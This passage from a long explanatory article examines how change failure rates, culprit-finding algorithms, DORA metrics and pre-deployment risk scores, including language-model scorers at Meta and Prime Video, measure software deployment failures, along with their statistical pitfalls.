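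Sometimes no single change is to blame. In *Learning from Past Mistakes* (2026), a case study at a software company, researchers could easily find out who had fixed each defect, because the issue tracker recorded it, but finding who had introduced the defect was much harder. A defect could build up over several changes by several people, none of whom had written the whole mistake. The researchers had an AI model reconstruct the history and treated its answers as candidates for a person to review.

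How certain we need to be about which change caused a failure depends on how the finding will be used. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which covers failures in AI agents' work, separates triage, which ranks suspects for investigation, from a verdict, which names the responsible step with enough evidence for another reviewer to challenge it. The same distinction applies to deployments. Gandalf can stop a rollout on suspicion because a mistaken stop loses some time and the team can resume. Keeping that suspicion on a developer's record, or using it to train a model, treats it as a verdict.

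### Searching for the culprit with tests

If a failure shows up in an automated test, engineers can find the cause by rerunning the test on earlier versions of the code. Suppose the test passed at version 100 and fails at version 116. One of the 16 changes since version 100 probably broke it. Engineers can then run the test at version 108. If it passes, the faulty change is one of the last eight, and if it fails, it is one of the first eight. Repeating this halving identifies the change in four runs.

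Google needs this search because its developers submit changes faster than it can run every test on each one. It tests many changes in batches after the merge, so it often finds a failure well after the change that caused it. Flaky tests make the search difficult because they can pass and fail on the same code. A test may be flaky because of a timing error in the code, faulty memory in the machine or a congested network.

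One false test result can make the search blame the wrong change. Suppose change 114 is the culprit, but the test fails by chance at version 108. The search discards everything after 108, then tries versions 104, 106 and 107. The test correctly passes each time, so the search blames change 108.

*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) describes Google's algorithm for finding the change that broke a test. The algorithm starts with an estimate of how often the test fails even when the code is fine. After each run, it updates the probability that each suspected change caused the failure. It stops when the probability for one change passes 99.99 percent or when it concludes that the original failure was a fluke. The calculation assumes that runs are independent, which isn't always true, since a busy machine or a certain time of day can make the same test fail repeatedly.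 In practice, Google measured an accuracy of 99.54 percent per broken test.

That is not good enough to justify reverting the culprit automatically. *SafeRevert* (Henderson, Kondareddy and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 77.37 percent of blamed changes were real culprits when each was counted once.

The two figures can both be correct because a faulty change often breaks many tests, while a sound change that is wrongly blamed is usually blamed for only a few. For example, if seven faulty changes break 60 tests each, and the search wrongly blames two sound changes for one flaky test each, it is right about 420 of 422 tests, or 99.5 percent. But it is right about only seven of the nine changes it blamed, or 78 percent. Reverting all nine would remove two sound changes.

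### When Google can revert automatically

At Google's scale, reverting every blamed change would have meant about 300 to 500 automatic reverts a day, roughly 20 to 130 of them wrong. Each wrong revert makes a developer debug another team's test, which the developer's change never affected. This is worst for developers of core libraries, because so many tests depend on their code that flaky failures are often blamed on them. Some had opted out of earlier automatic systems for this reason.

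Google's existing rule was to revert a change only if it was blamed for breaking at least ten tests. SafeRevert replaces this rule with a machine-learning model that estimates whether a blamed change is a true culprit. Besides the number of tests the change is blamed for breaking, the model uses the size of the change, the number of reviewers, the words in its description, the number of other suspects and how flaky the tests have been. It scores each change from 0 to 1, and the system reverts only those above a threshold chosen to keep wrong reverts as rare as possible.

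Google also defined "safe" in advance as fewer than 1 percent of reverts being wrong, with fewer than 14 wrong reverts in the final two-week trial and no more than five on any day. It based these limits on how many complaints the two engineers on call each week could handle. To check whether a revert was wrong, Google reran the tests many more times, including at later times of day and in different orders.

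The data covered 25,137 blamed changes over about three and a half months. The researchers trained the model on the earlier months and tested the final version on the last two weeks.

| Final two weeks | Ten-test rule | SafeRevert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of true culprits reverted (recall) | 26.3% | 55.7% |
| Correct reverts | 860 | 1,823 |
| Share of reverts that were wrong | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong reverts per day | 0.86 | 0.6 |

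The history of flaky tests was the most useful group of inputs and raised recall by 17 percent in an earlier comparison. SafeRevert met its safety limits and found about twice as many culprits as the old rule, but left 44 percent of culprits for people to handle. The trial used stored data because Google was still building the live system. Henderson and colleagues warn that some of that data might not be available in time for a real decision.

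SafeRevert's accuracy doesn't carry over to failures in production. A test can be rerun on old versions of the code, but a production failure can depend on conditions nobody can recreate, such as a bank being offline while a different version of the payout service was running. SafeRevert's reverts also happen in the repository, so a company that used Google's revert log as a list of harmful changes would be counting changes that broke tests, many of which may never have reached a user.

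### How long a bad change takes to show

Any count of failures needs an observation window, after which a change without a recorded failure counts as a success. The payout change failed within a day. TrueLayer took nine days to deploy a fix for its retry fault. Gandalf has one process that covers the hour before and after a deployment and another that covers 30 days, because some faults appear only when a customer uses a particular function.

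Reverts can take much longer. *Impact of Tool Support in Patch Construction* (Koyuncu, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2017) studied bug-fixing patches in Linux up to October 2016. It compared patches that developers wrote by hand from a bug report, patches they wrote after a bug-detection tool found the bug, and patches that a tool generated from a fixed pattern. It then looked for later commits that explicitly reverted one of these patches.

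| Type of patch | Share later reverted | Median time to revert |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written by hand from a bug report | 2.81% | 60 days |
| Written after a tool's warning | 0.27% | 250 days |
| Generated from a pattern | 0.32% | 20 days |

The 250-day median is weak evidence because it seems to be based on only about two reverts. The study lists roughly 730 patches written after a tool's warning, and 0.27 percent of them were reverted. The other medians are based on about 124 reverts of handwritten patches and 13 of generated ones.

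A fixed window would distort the revert rates of those two groups. After 60 days, only half of the reverts of handwritten patches had happened, so a 60-day window would give a revert rate of about 1.4 percent instead of 2.8. A 30-day window would be worse for comparisons, because it would count more than half of the reverts of generated patches but fewer than half of the reverts of handwritten ones. Handwritten patches were eventually about nine times as likely to be reverted as generated ones, and the 30-day window would make that gap look smaller.

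The Linux delays don't translate directly to an online service. The study measures each delay from when a patch enters the main code, and users may not install that version for months, whereas a change to a web service receives real traffic within minutes. The study also leaves out patches that developers corrected without an explicit revert. But the same bias affects any comparison of recent and older changes, because the recent ones have had less time to fail. A company that compares last week's changes with last year's should count only the failures that occurred within the same number of days after each change.

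A longer window has its own drawback when the company assigns blame by timing. More unrelated faults occur during the window, and each could be blamed on more deployments. Gandalf's discount for older rollouts is meant to reduce this problem. Without it, precision fell by 58.8 percent, partly because the system kept blaming an old rollout for a fault after engineers had fixed it and a new component had started causing it.

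## How much a failure rate can tell: small numbers, mixed work and validity

Even a company that found every failure and traced each one to the right change could misread its failure rate. A team with few deployments can have a high or low rate in a given quarter by luck, and the rate also changes when the work gets easier or harder. It is also unclear whether a low rate is associated with other things a company wants, such as higher profits.

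### Small numbers

Suppose a team makes 40 deployments in a quarter and two of them fail. Its failure rate for the quarter is exactly 5 percent. But managers usually want to know how often the team's deployments tend to fail, and two failures are weak evidence of that. A confidence interval gives the range of underlying rates that fit the data reasonably well. For small counts, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

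[p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)] ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

If 2 of 40 deployments fail, the observed failure rate is 5 percent, but the 95 percent Wilson interval runs from 1.4 to 16.5 percent. That range includes rates in all four of Apache DevLake's performance tiers, from elite to low.

| Deployments | Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 2 | 5% | 1.4–16.5% |
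| 100 | 5 | 5% | 2.2–11.2% |
| 400 | 20 | 5% | 3.3–7.6% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 3.8–6.5% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5% | 4.6–5.4% |

A perfect record is also weaker evidence than it looks. With no failures in 40 deployments, the interval still reaches 8.8 percent. A team with a true failure rate of 5 percent and 40 deployments a quarter will have no failures in about one of every eight quarters, and four or more failures (a rate of at least 10 percent) in about one of every seven. Among ten such teams, there is roughly a 75 percent chance that at least one has a perfect quarter by luck alone.

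Comparing two rates takes even more data. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference where none exists, and want an 80 percent chance (the test's "power") of detecting a real one. The number of deployments they need in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Telling a 5 percent failure rate from a 6 percent one takes 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0564) ÷ 0.0001, or about 8,150 deployments in each group. A team that deploys ten times every working day makes about 2,500 deployments a year, so it would need more than three years of data both before and after a change in its working methods. Larger differences require fewer deployments per group: about 2,550 to tell 6 percent from 8, 430 to tell 5 from 10, and 72 to tell 5 from 20.

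Both formulas assume that deployments fail independently. Real failures cluster, for instance when one database problem breaks three releases in an afternoon, so the true uncertainty is usually larger than the formulas suggest. The formulas also can't correct for unrecorded failures or failures blamed on the wrong change. More data with the same errors narrows the interval without correcting the rate.

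Pooling data from many teams makes a change in the failure rate easier to detect. Alenezi (2026), in *How AI Changes DevOps Performance*, simulated 5,000 software teams, most of which adopted AI tools at some point during a year. In the simulation, the tools raised the failure rate by about four percentage points on average. A study would need about 48 teams to detect that increase with 89 percent power, whereas 12 were enough to detect the effect on deployment frequency. These numbers are optimistic because the simulated data had no errors. Alenezi concludes that before-and-after studies of a single team cannot detect effects of this size on the failure rate.

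Alenezi cites a study by Gunawan and colleagues in which a team's change failure rate was 14.3 percent without an AI-assisted pipeline and 8.7 percent with one. The study covered 42 changes in total. If the two groups were about equal in size, the improvement amounts to roughly one failure.

### Easy work, hard work and smaller deployments

A failure rate can also change when nobody's work has become better or worse. Suppose a team makes 1,000 deployments a year and 5 percent of them fail. The next year it makes 1,000 similar deployments, which fail at the same rate, plus 1,000 routine ones, such as edits to help pages, of which 1 percent fail. The team now has 60 failures instead of 50, but its failure rate has dropped from 5 percent to 3 percent because the case mix, the blend of easy and hard changes, is different.

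Case mix can even hide an improvement. In the third year, the team gets better at both kinds of work, and its failure rates fall to 4 percent for hard deployments and 0.8 percent for routine ones. But it now makes 1,500 hard deployments and 500 routine ones. It therefore has 60 + 4 = 64 failures in 2,000 deployments, and its overall rate rises from 3 percent to 3.2 percent.

The usual remedy is to calculate a rate for each kind of work and apply those rates to a fixed mix. With half the deployments hard and half routine, the team's rate would have been 3 percent in the second year and 2.4 percent in the third, which correctly shows an improvement. But somebody has to sort the deployments into kinds, and each kind has fewer deployments. Harvey advises measuring one application at a time and warns against blending the metrics of several teams. This is good advice about case mix, but it leaves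 each team with a smaller sample and a wider interval.

Deployment size also affects the failure rate. If each change has an independent 2 percent chance of causing a failure, a deployment of ten changes fails 18.3 percent of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰) and a deployment of five fails 9.6 percent of the time. A team that ships 100 changes can expect 1.8 failed deployments if it ships them in ten deployments of ten, and 1.9 if it ships them in twenty deployments of five. The smaller deployments almost halve the failure rate, although the code is no safer and the number of failed deployments rises slightly. A team might split its deployments on purpose to improve its figures, but the rate also falls for a team that starts deploying more often for other reasons.

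Alenezi's simulation shows how large this effect could be. In one experiment, AI agents took over jobs such as writing tests, repairing failed builds and speeding up releases. In a team with weak engineering practices, the failure rate fell from 23.5 to 16.7 percent, but failed deployments only fell from 0.85 to 0.81 a week, because most of the drop in the rate came from deploying more often, with fewer changes each time. In a team with strong practices, the rate barely changed, from 1.8 to 1.7 percent, while failed deployments rose from 0.31 to 0.41 a week. Alenezi chose the simulation's inputs, so these figures don't describe any real company. But a real company's failure rate can also fall while its failed deployments rise, so Alenezi sensibly recommends reporting the number of failures per week next to the rate.

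When a smaller deployment breaks something, engineers have fewer changes to check, and a rollback removes fewer good changes. A falling change failure rate may therefore reflect a better release process, but it is not by itself evidence that developers are writing safer code.

### Glitches and day-long outages

The failure rate gives every failure the same weight. For example, two payment companies might each make 100 deployments. The first has five failures, each of which stops 1 percent of payments for five minutes. The second has two failures, one just like those and one that stops all payments for a day. The second company has the lower failure rate, 2 percent compared with 5 percent, even though its failures stop a much larger share of its payments.

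One correction is to weight each failure by its length and the share of payments it stopped. By this measure, the first company lost the equivalent of 15 seconds of complete outage, and the second lost just over 24 hours. Length alone would be a poor weight, because Verica, which collected public incident reports in a database called VOID, found no relationship between how long an incident lasted and how bad it was. Severity levels could serve as weights instead, but someone would have to decide how many SEV-4s equal one SEV-1.

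Weighting also has a statistical drawback, because one rare disaster can outweigh everything else in the data. DORA's old recovery metric, mean time to recover (MTTR), has the same known problem. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report, Davidovič tested averages like MTTR by simulation and concluded that they are poorly suited to making decisions or tracking trends. Such a simulation draws two random sets of incidents from a company's history, shortens every incident in one set, and checks how often that set has the lower average. If the average were a useful measure, it would nearly always be lower for the shortened set.

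*The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) describes experiments with data from three companies, which had 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents. Verica later ran similar experiments with the incidents in its own database. CSO, a security magazine, reported that shortening incidents by 10 percent did not reliably lower their calculated average length, however many incidents the researchers used.

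A few very long incidents can largely determine a team's average incident length. Surfing Complexity's blog post *MTTR* (2024) compares two patterns. In one, lengths cluster around an average of 15 minutes, and a two-hour incident practically never happens. In the other, the most common length is one minute, but very long incidents occasionally occur. Real incidents look more like the second pattern. Suppose a team has nine incidents of 20 minutes and one of 1,000 minutes, for an average of 118 minutes. The next year, nine incidents last 10 minutes each and one lasts 1,200. The average rises to 129 minutes, even though the team resolved nine of its ten incidents twice as fast. The median would fall from 20 minutes to 10, but it would not reflect the length of the long outage.

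The plain failure rate is less sensitive to extreme outages than MTTR, because even the worst outage adds only one to the count, and its confidence interval narrows as deployments accumulate. A severity-weighted rate is closer to what customers care about but would have much the same problem as MTTR. A company that wants both can keep the plain rate and examine its few worst incidents individually, which is close to what Nash recommends.

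### Why the failure rate did not fit with the other metrics

DORA's researchers also wanted to measure something broader than failures, which in 2014 they called IT performance. Nobody can observe it directly, so they treated it as a latent construct, a quality that researchers infer from several measurements that should rise and fall together. Happiness is a standard example. A survey might ask people how they feel, think and act, and if the answers go together, the researchers assume that they reflect happiness. If the answers to one question don't follow the others, researchers say that the question "doesn't load". In a talk published by IT Revolution, Nicole Forsgren, one of DORA's original researchers, compared the test to sorting cards, where the bad question "just ends up in a weird pile".

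DORA's first study, Puppet Labs' *2014 State of DevOps Report*, left change failure rate out of its measure of IT performance because, in more than 9,200 survey responses, only the other three metrics correlated well enough to form one construct. In these data, a team's speed was a poor guide to how often its changes failed. This doesn't show that the failure rate was inaccurate or unimportant, since a measure can be valid without correlating with the others.

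The researchers also found no specific practice that correlated with the failure rate, yet high performers had failure rates 50 percent lower than medium and low performers. Both findings can be true if medium and low performers had similar failure rates, so that the rate distinguished only the high performers.

The problem persisted after DORA restored the failure rate in 2015. In 2016 two of its researchers wrote on the software site TechBeacon that the failure rate was still not statistically part of IT performance. This surprised them, and they suggested that the rate might also be measuring quality. That year, medium performers had higher failure rates than low performers, according to RedMonk's *DORA Report 2024* (2024). A similar reversal appeared in DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2024), where, from elite to low, the four groups had failure rates of 5, 20, 10 and 40 percent.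 The second group deployed more often than the third but had twice the failure rate. DORA called the faster group "high" and the more stable one "medium", and acknowledged that this was a choice.

By 2024, the failure rate correlated strongly with the other three metrics, but DORA still couldn't combine all four into one factor. A single factor works only if one underlying quality accounts for the correlations among all four metrics, and a metric can correlate with the others while also reflecting something they don't.

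DORA suspected that the change failure rate reflected how much repair work a team does, so its 2024 survey asked about rework. The answers correlated with the failure rate, and the two formed a reliable factor of their own. DORA therefore added deployment rework rate to its metrics and now treats speed and stability as separate qualities. More than half of the teams surveyed performed differently on speed than on stability.

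This is a sensible fix to the model but only modest evidence about the metric. A hotfix after a failed deployment belongs in the rework count, so the two measures partly count the same events, and each respondent answered both questions. Agreement between the measures shows that respondents were consistent, but either answer could still differ from the deployment logs.

### Whether the metrics predict how an organization performs

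Harvey writes that DORA's research shows that the metrics predict better organizational performance and well-being. If that is right, a company has a reason to care about its failure rate beyond the failures themselves.

The best-known evidence, from 2014, is that firms with high IT performance were twice as likely to exceed their goals for profitability, market share and productivity. But the researchers had already dropped the failure rate from their definition of IT performance, so this result supports only the other three metrics. Later studies included the failure rate, but they also relied on surveys in which people described both their software delivery and their organization's success.

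The first objection to using a survey is that people may not know the answers. RedMonk, for example, asks whether developers can accurately judge how well their product or team is doing. On TechBeacon, the DORA researchers replied that logs can be wrong too, and that when they asked a conference audience, more people had seen bad data in system logs than in surveys. They added that nobody could get system data from thousands of companies, and that statistical tests can check whether respondents understood a question in the same way. These are fair points, but such tests check whether answers are consistent with each other, so they can miss an error that a whole group of respondents shares.

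A more serious problem is that the same person reports both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Someone who likes their job may rate both the deployments and the company's prospects generously, while a frustrated colleague at the same company rates both poorly. The two ratings would then correlate even if deployments had no effect on profits. DORA does test whether its questions measure distinct things, and in 2024 it added interviews with 11 people. This helps rule out that respondents treated two questions as the same one, but a general good or bad mood could still produce a moderate correlation.

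The 2014 researchers tried one check that did not rely on self-reported success. About 1,000 respondents named their employers, which included 355 publicly traded companies. The companies with high-performing IT teams had 50 percent higher growth in market value over three years than those with low-performing ones. The researchers rightly called this result preliminary. They reported that the 355 companies had all outperformed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, so the sample was not typical. The survey took place in December 2013 and the report came out in 2014, so most of the three years of growth must have come before the survey.

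Good software delivery might raise profits, but profitable companies can also afford better engineers and tools. The 2014 report describes a "virtuous circle" in which a company's performance improves the stability of its IT. DORA's survey captures a single moment, so it can't show which came first. DORA acknowledged in 2024 that it had not run a proper experiment or followed the same teams over time.

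Forsgren (2016) defended the word "predict" in a conference talk, arguing that researchers may use it if they follow subjects over time, run a randomized experiment or base their design on an existing theory. DORA relied on theory and reported only correlations where it had none. This is a weaker meaning of "predict" than most managers will have in mind, since no one measured the failure rate first and the profits later.

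More recently, DORA has drawn diagrams of what might cause what and then adjusted for other influences. Its example is ice cream and shark attacks, which rise together because hot weather sends people to both ice cream stands and beaches. Adjusting for temperature removes the false link. The method works if the researchers have thought of the right influences and measured them well, which is hard to guarantee for something as complicated as a company's success.

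A stronger test would calculate failure rates from many companies' deployment logs and compare them with audited profits over the following years. Published tests like this are hard to find. Companies seldom release their logs, and researchers would have to apply one definition of failure to all of them. The surveys show only that people who report fast and reliable software delivery also tend to report that their organizations are doing well. They give a company little reason to expect that cutting one team's failure rate from 8 percent to 6 will raise profits.

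## Risk scores that predict failure before a change ships

A risk score forecasts whether a single change will fail before that change ships, while a failure rate is calculated from many past deployments. The payout company had to wait until the end of the quarter to calculate its failure rate, but a model could have scored the payout change on Tuesday morning, before anything broke.

One outcome can't show whether a score was right. If a model gives a change a 2 percent chance of causing an incident and the change causes one, the score may still have been correct, since about two in every hundred such changes should cause an incident. Researchers test a model on thousands of past changes whose outcomes they know. A model is calibrated if about 2 percent of the changes it scores at 2 percent fail. It ranks well if the changes that failed mostly scored higher than the ones that didn't. The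 best-documented systems are built to rank changes, and their scores can be far from real probabilities.

### From Bell Labs to Meta

Mockus and Weiss published an early model for predicting the risk of individual changes at Bell Labs in 2000. It estimated the probability that a requested modification to the 5ESS, a telephone network switch, would introduce a defect, according to *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*. Older models had mostly ranked files by how likely they were to contain bugs. Scoring each change, which researchers call "just-in-time" prediction, can warn developers as soon as they submit the code, while they still remember why they made the edit.

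Mockus later worked on Meta's system, the Diff Risk Score. Just before it adopted a risk model, Meta relied on a list of the parts of the code that experts considered most important. Mockus, Abreu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale*, checked that list against past data. Holding back every change that touched a listed path would have stopped 27.3 percent of changes and caught 38 percent of those that caused SEVs (serious incidents). A statistical model that scored files would have caught 56 percent while holding the same number of changes, and a model that scored whole changes would have caught 60.8 percent. Most of the gain came from replacing the experts' list with the file-scoring model.

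### Meta's labels and its regression model

Meta's model learns from past changes, each labelled 1 if it caused a SEV and 0 if it did not. Experts review every SEV and identify its trigger. Abreu and colleagues point out that most published research instead works backwards from the later fix. Meta's labels are probably better than most, though experts make attribution errors too. The score forecasts only recorded incidents, not bugs in general, and a change that caused a short outage gets the same label as one that caused a day-long outage.

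The training data held 855,282 changes from one organization within Meta, of which 1,981, or 0.23 percent, had caused a SEV. The model that Meta was using in 2024 was a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of facts about a change into a number between 0 and 1:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is a fact about the change (a "feature"), and each b is a weight that the model learns from past changes. As an example with made-up weights, suppose an ordinary change has a sum of −6.5, which gives a score of 0.15 percent. If an earlier SEV involved the same file and that feature has a weight of 1.1, the sum rises to −5.4 and the score to 0.45 percent.

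Meta's engineers calculated almost 100 candidate features and kept about a dozen. Many candidates measured nearly the same thing, so the engineers chose one from each group of similar features, preferring those that developers could understand and act on.

| Aspect | Features in the regression |
| --- | --- |
| Size and type of edit | Lines added and deleted relative to the size of the file; whether the change creates new files |
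| Spread | Number of files changed; number of people who have modified those files |
| Criticality | Whether an earlier SEV involved the file or its folder; whether the file belongs to a highly critical service |
| Code | Logical complexity of the files; programming language |
| Author's experience | Whether the author created the file; number of changes the author has landed before |

None of these features describes what the new code does. A change that only adds comments can't cause a SEV, but the regression may flag it because the file has a bad history. The payout change would have looked safe on most of these features because it edited one line in one file. Only the payout service's importance or past record could have raised the change's score much.

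The weights also don't show what causes incidents. The number of reviewers was one of the three most important features in the change-level model that Mockus and colleagues describe. Engineers may ask for more reviewers when a change already looks dangerous. If so, removing a reviewer would lower the score without making the change safer.

### How a language model produces a score

A language model can take the edit itself as input. Abreu and colleagues built several models that do this. They based the best one, iDiffLlama-13B, on CodeLlama, a publicly available model for writing code, and trained it in two stages.

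In the first stage, the model learned to predict the text of Meta's code and past changes, and so learned how a change's title, summary and test plan relate to the lines it edits. This stage used no data on which changes had caused incidents.

The second stage, which Abreu and colleagues call risk alignment, used the labels. Each training example contained a change's title, its test plan and its edited code, followed by a 0 or a 1, and the model learned to produce that digit. Because SEVs are so rare, a model could be right almost every time by always answering 0. The researchers therefore resampled the training data to include five harmless changes for each harmful one, but left the test data in its real proportions.

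To score a new change, the system gives the model the same kind of text without the final digit. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) that could come next, and the score comes from the probabilities of "0" and "1". If "1" gets 0.03 and "0" gets 0.97, the score is 0.03. This gives a fine-grained ranking even though the training examples contained only two answers. Abreu and colleagues chose not to ask a model to write a risk score directly, because it might use a different scale for each change.

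Because of the resampling, the score can't be read as a probability. One in six changes in the resampled data had caused a SEV, compared with about one in 430 in the original data. If the model matched its training data perfectly, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a real risk of only about 1.1 percent. Correcting for the resampling doesn't alter the order of the scores, so they can still be used to rank changes by risk.

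### What Meta's models caught

Abreu and colleagues tested the models on 181,052 later changes, from July to early October 2023, of which 305 had caused SEVs. They measured the capture rate, which is the share of incident-causing changes that fall within the riskiest 5, 10 or 50 percent of all changes by score. Picking the same percentages of changes at random would capture 5, 10 or 50 percent of the incident-causing ones.

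| Model | Riskiest 5% | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| StarBERT, an older type of language model | 11.5% | 23.6% | 68.9% |
| iDiffLlama-13B without risk alignment | 12.1% | 22.6% | 75.7% |
| iCodeLlama-34B with risk alignment | 23.6% | 35.7% | 83.0% |
| iDiffLlama-13B with risk alignment | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

The best language model, iDiffLlama-13B, caught 1.40, 1.52 and 1.05 times as many incident-causing changes as the regression at the three levels. Without risk alignment, the same model did worse than the regression. In that version, the researchers used the model to convert each change into a list of numbers and trained a small separate classifier on them. iCodeLlama-34B caught fewer incident-causing changes than iDiffLlama-13B at every level, although it is more than twice the size and went through the same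 risk alignment. Its first stage of training covered only code and documentation, not past changes.

At the 10 percent level, the best model caught 129 of the 305 and the regression caught 85, a difference too large to attribute to chance. At 50 percent, the model caught 270 and the regression caught 258, a difference that could be chance. The model also beat the regression in a second organization at Meta, whose code it had not trained on. At the 10 percent level, it caught 39.4 percent of the 160 SEVs there, compared with 26.3 percent for that organization's own regression.

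These results are now out of date. Abreu (2024), in slides for a talk with the same title as the paper, listed iDiffLlama-13B as the planned replacement for the regression. By 2026 Meta had a version based on the much larger Llama3-70B, which *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, 2026) used. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) explains the score with an example in which flagging 10 percent of changes catches 60 percent of those that cause incidents. That would be a large improvement on 42 percent, but the paper offers it as an illustration and describes no test behind it. Liu and colleagues still quote "over 40%" for flagging 10 percent of changes, a figure from the 2024 work.

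### Why more than 99 percent of flags are false alarms

Capture rate is another name for recall, measured at a fixed number of flags. It leaves out precision, the share of flagged changes that really cause incidents. The two are linked by the base rate, the share of all changes that cause incidents:

precision = base rate × capture rate ÷ share of changes flagged

Suppose 100 of 100,000 changes cause incidents. A model flags the riskiest 10,000 changes and catches 42 of the 100. Its precision is 42 ÷ 10,000, or 0.42 percent, and the other 9,958 flags are false alarms. If it caught 60, as in Meta's illustration, 99.4 percent of the flags would still be false. In Meta's 2023 test, the base rate was 0.17 percent, a little higher than the 0.1 percent in this example. When the model flagged the riskiest 10 percent of changes, about one flagged change in 140 had caused a SEV.

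A better model would not raise precision much if it still had to flag 10,000 changes. There are only 100 failures to find, so even a perfect model would be wrong about 9,900 of the changes it flagged. Precision can rise a lot only if the model flags far fewer changes and is very accurate about the ones it ranks as riskiest. At Meta, flagging 5 percent of changes instead of 10 raised precision only from about 0.7 to 0.9 percent, and the model missed 49 of the 129 failures it had caught before.

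In the example, a flagged change is still about 6.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one (0.42 percent against 58 ÷ 90,000, or 0.064 percent). If an engineer spends 15 minutes on each flag, the 10,000 flags take 2,500 hours, or about 60 hours for each incident-causing change among them. That could be worthwhile for a company whose outages cost millions, provided the extra review finds the fault. The capture rate doesn't measure this, because it counts every incident-causing change that was flagged, even if a developer looked at it again and shipped it anyway.

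Some published measures make rare events look easier to predict than they are. In *Learning from Change*, Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) studied 175,000 changes at the bank ING, about 2.4 percent of which had caused high-priority incidents. They trained three models on eight months of changes, tuned them on the next two and tested them on the last two. Their preferred model, LightGBM, had a "weighted recall" of 0.91 but a precision of 0.02, so the changes it flagged were about as likely to cause an incident as the average change at the bank.

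Weighted recall averages the recall for harmful and harmless changes in proportion to their numbers, which makes it equal to accuracy, the share of all changes the model classifies correctly. A model that never flagged anything would score about 0.98 at ING. Kapel and colleagues also gave extra weight to changes that caused serious incidents, which would lower that score to roughly 0.9, still level with LightGBM's.

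The ranking results are more encouraging. Given one harmful and one harmless change picked at random, the bank's existing rules score the harmful one higher about 55 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for LightGBM and 71 percent for another model, XGBoost. Kapel and colleagues recommend using the scores to rank changes for attention rather than as yes-or-no alarms, which fits this evidence much better than the 0.91 does.

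Test data with too few harmless changes also makes models look more accurate than they are. *Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (2025) retested models that predict which changes introduce security holes, using data from Linux and the video software FFmpeg with a realistic share of harmless changes. The models' scores on a standard summary of precision across all levels of recall fell by 89 to 98 percent.

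### Amazon Prime Video's risk model

Amazon's streaming service, Prime Video, reported much higher precision than Meta or ING. Prime Video blocks all deployments during big live broadcasts such as football matches. In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), Kurup, Vyas and colleagues wanted to find the changes that could safely go ahead.

Kurup and colleagues started with 377 "Correction of Error" reports on incidents caused by changes. Amazon engineers must write such a report after an incident. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an AI model, extracted the code reviews identified in each report as the cause, and experts checked the links for 2024 by hand. The researchers then kept only the 40 software packages with the most such reviews, which left 100 reviews. From these they identified 149 risky commits in three programming languages. Choosing reliable labels over a large data set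 was sensible, but it left them with few examples.

Kurup and colleagues added 2,831 safe commits, 19 for each risky one. They call this ratio natural because about 5 percent of Prime Video's production commits lead to a reported incident. That rate is about 30 times the one in Meta's test data. They don't explain how they selected the safe commits.

The model uses 28 features. Unlike Meta's regression, it uses none about the author or the history of the code, which protects developers' privacy and lets it score changes in a new project. The features include file length, complexity and number of functions, as well as the size of the edit, style violations and the purpose of the change. Claude extracted most of the values, which agreed reasonably well with those from conventional scripts on 60 samples (a correlation of 0.73).

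The researchers also ran the models on ApacheJIT, a public collection of changes from 14 open-source projects, which they sampled to the same 1:19 ratio. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It is high only when both are high.

| Model | Prime Video: precision | Recall | F1 | ApacheJIT: precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
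| XGBoost | 0.926 | 0.788 | 0.846 | 0.689 | 0.875 | 0.771 |
| Random forest | 0.811 | 0.830 | 0.815 | 0.603 | 0.978 | 0.746 |
| Logistic regression | 0.116 | 0.199 | 0.145 | 0.124 | 0.218 | 0.158 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown six examples | 0.157 | 0.779 | 0.261 | 0.127 | 0.872 | 0.222 |

The paper's summary reports a recall of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.81 for the best model, XGBoost, but these are averages over two data sets. On Prime Video's own code, recall was 0.788 and F1 was 0.846, compared with 0.875 and 0.771 on the other data set. At that recall, the model caught about 117 of Prime Video's 149 risky commits and missed about 32. It also raised about nine false alarms among the 2,831 safe commits.

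That precision depends on the 1:19 ratio. If the model had the same recall and false alarm rate in the earlier example, where 100 of 100,000 changes cause incidents, it would catch 79 of the 100 and raise about 330 false alarms, so its precision would drop from 93 percent to 19 percent. Even so, it would find 79 percent of the harmful changes by flagging 0.4 percent of all changes, whereas Meta's best model of 2024 had to flag 10 percent to find 42 percent. A gap this large between two competent teams is hard to attribute to something like better features without checking the test itself.

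Kurup and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, which splits the commits into ten parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other nine. This method ignores dates, so a model can be trained on later commits and tested on earlier ones. It can also put closely related commits in both the training and test sets. The 149 risky commits came from 100 reviews, and two commits from one review may well edit the same file. Their file-level features, such as length and complexity, would then be nearly identical, and a flexible model like XGBoost could recognize the file without having learned anything general about risk.

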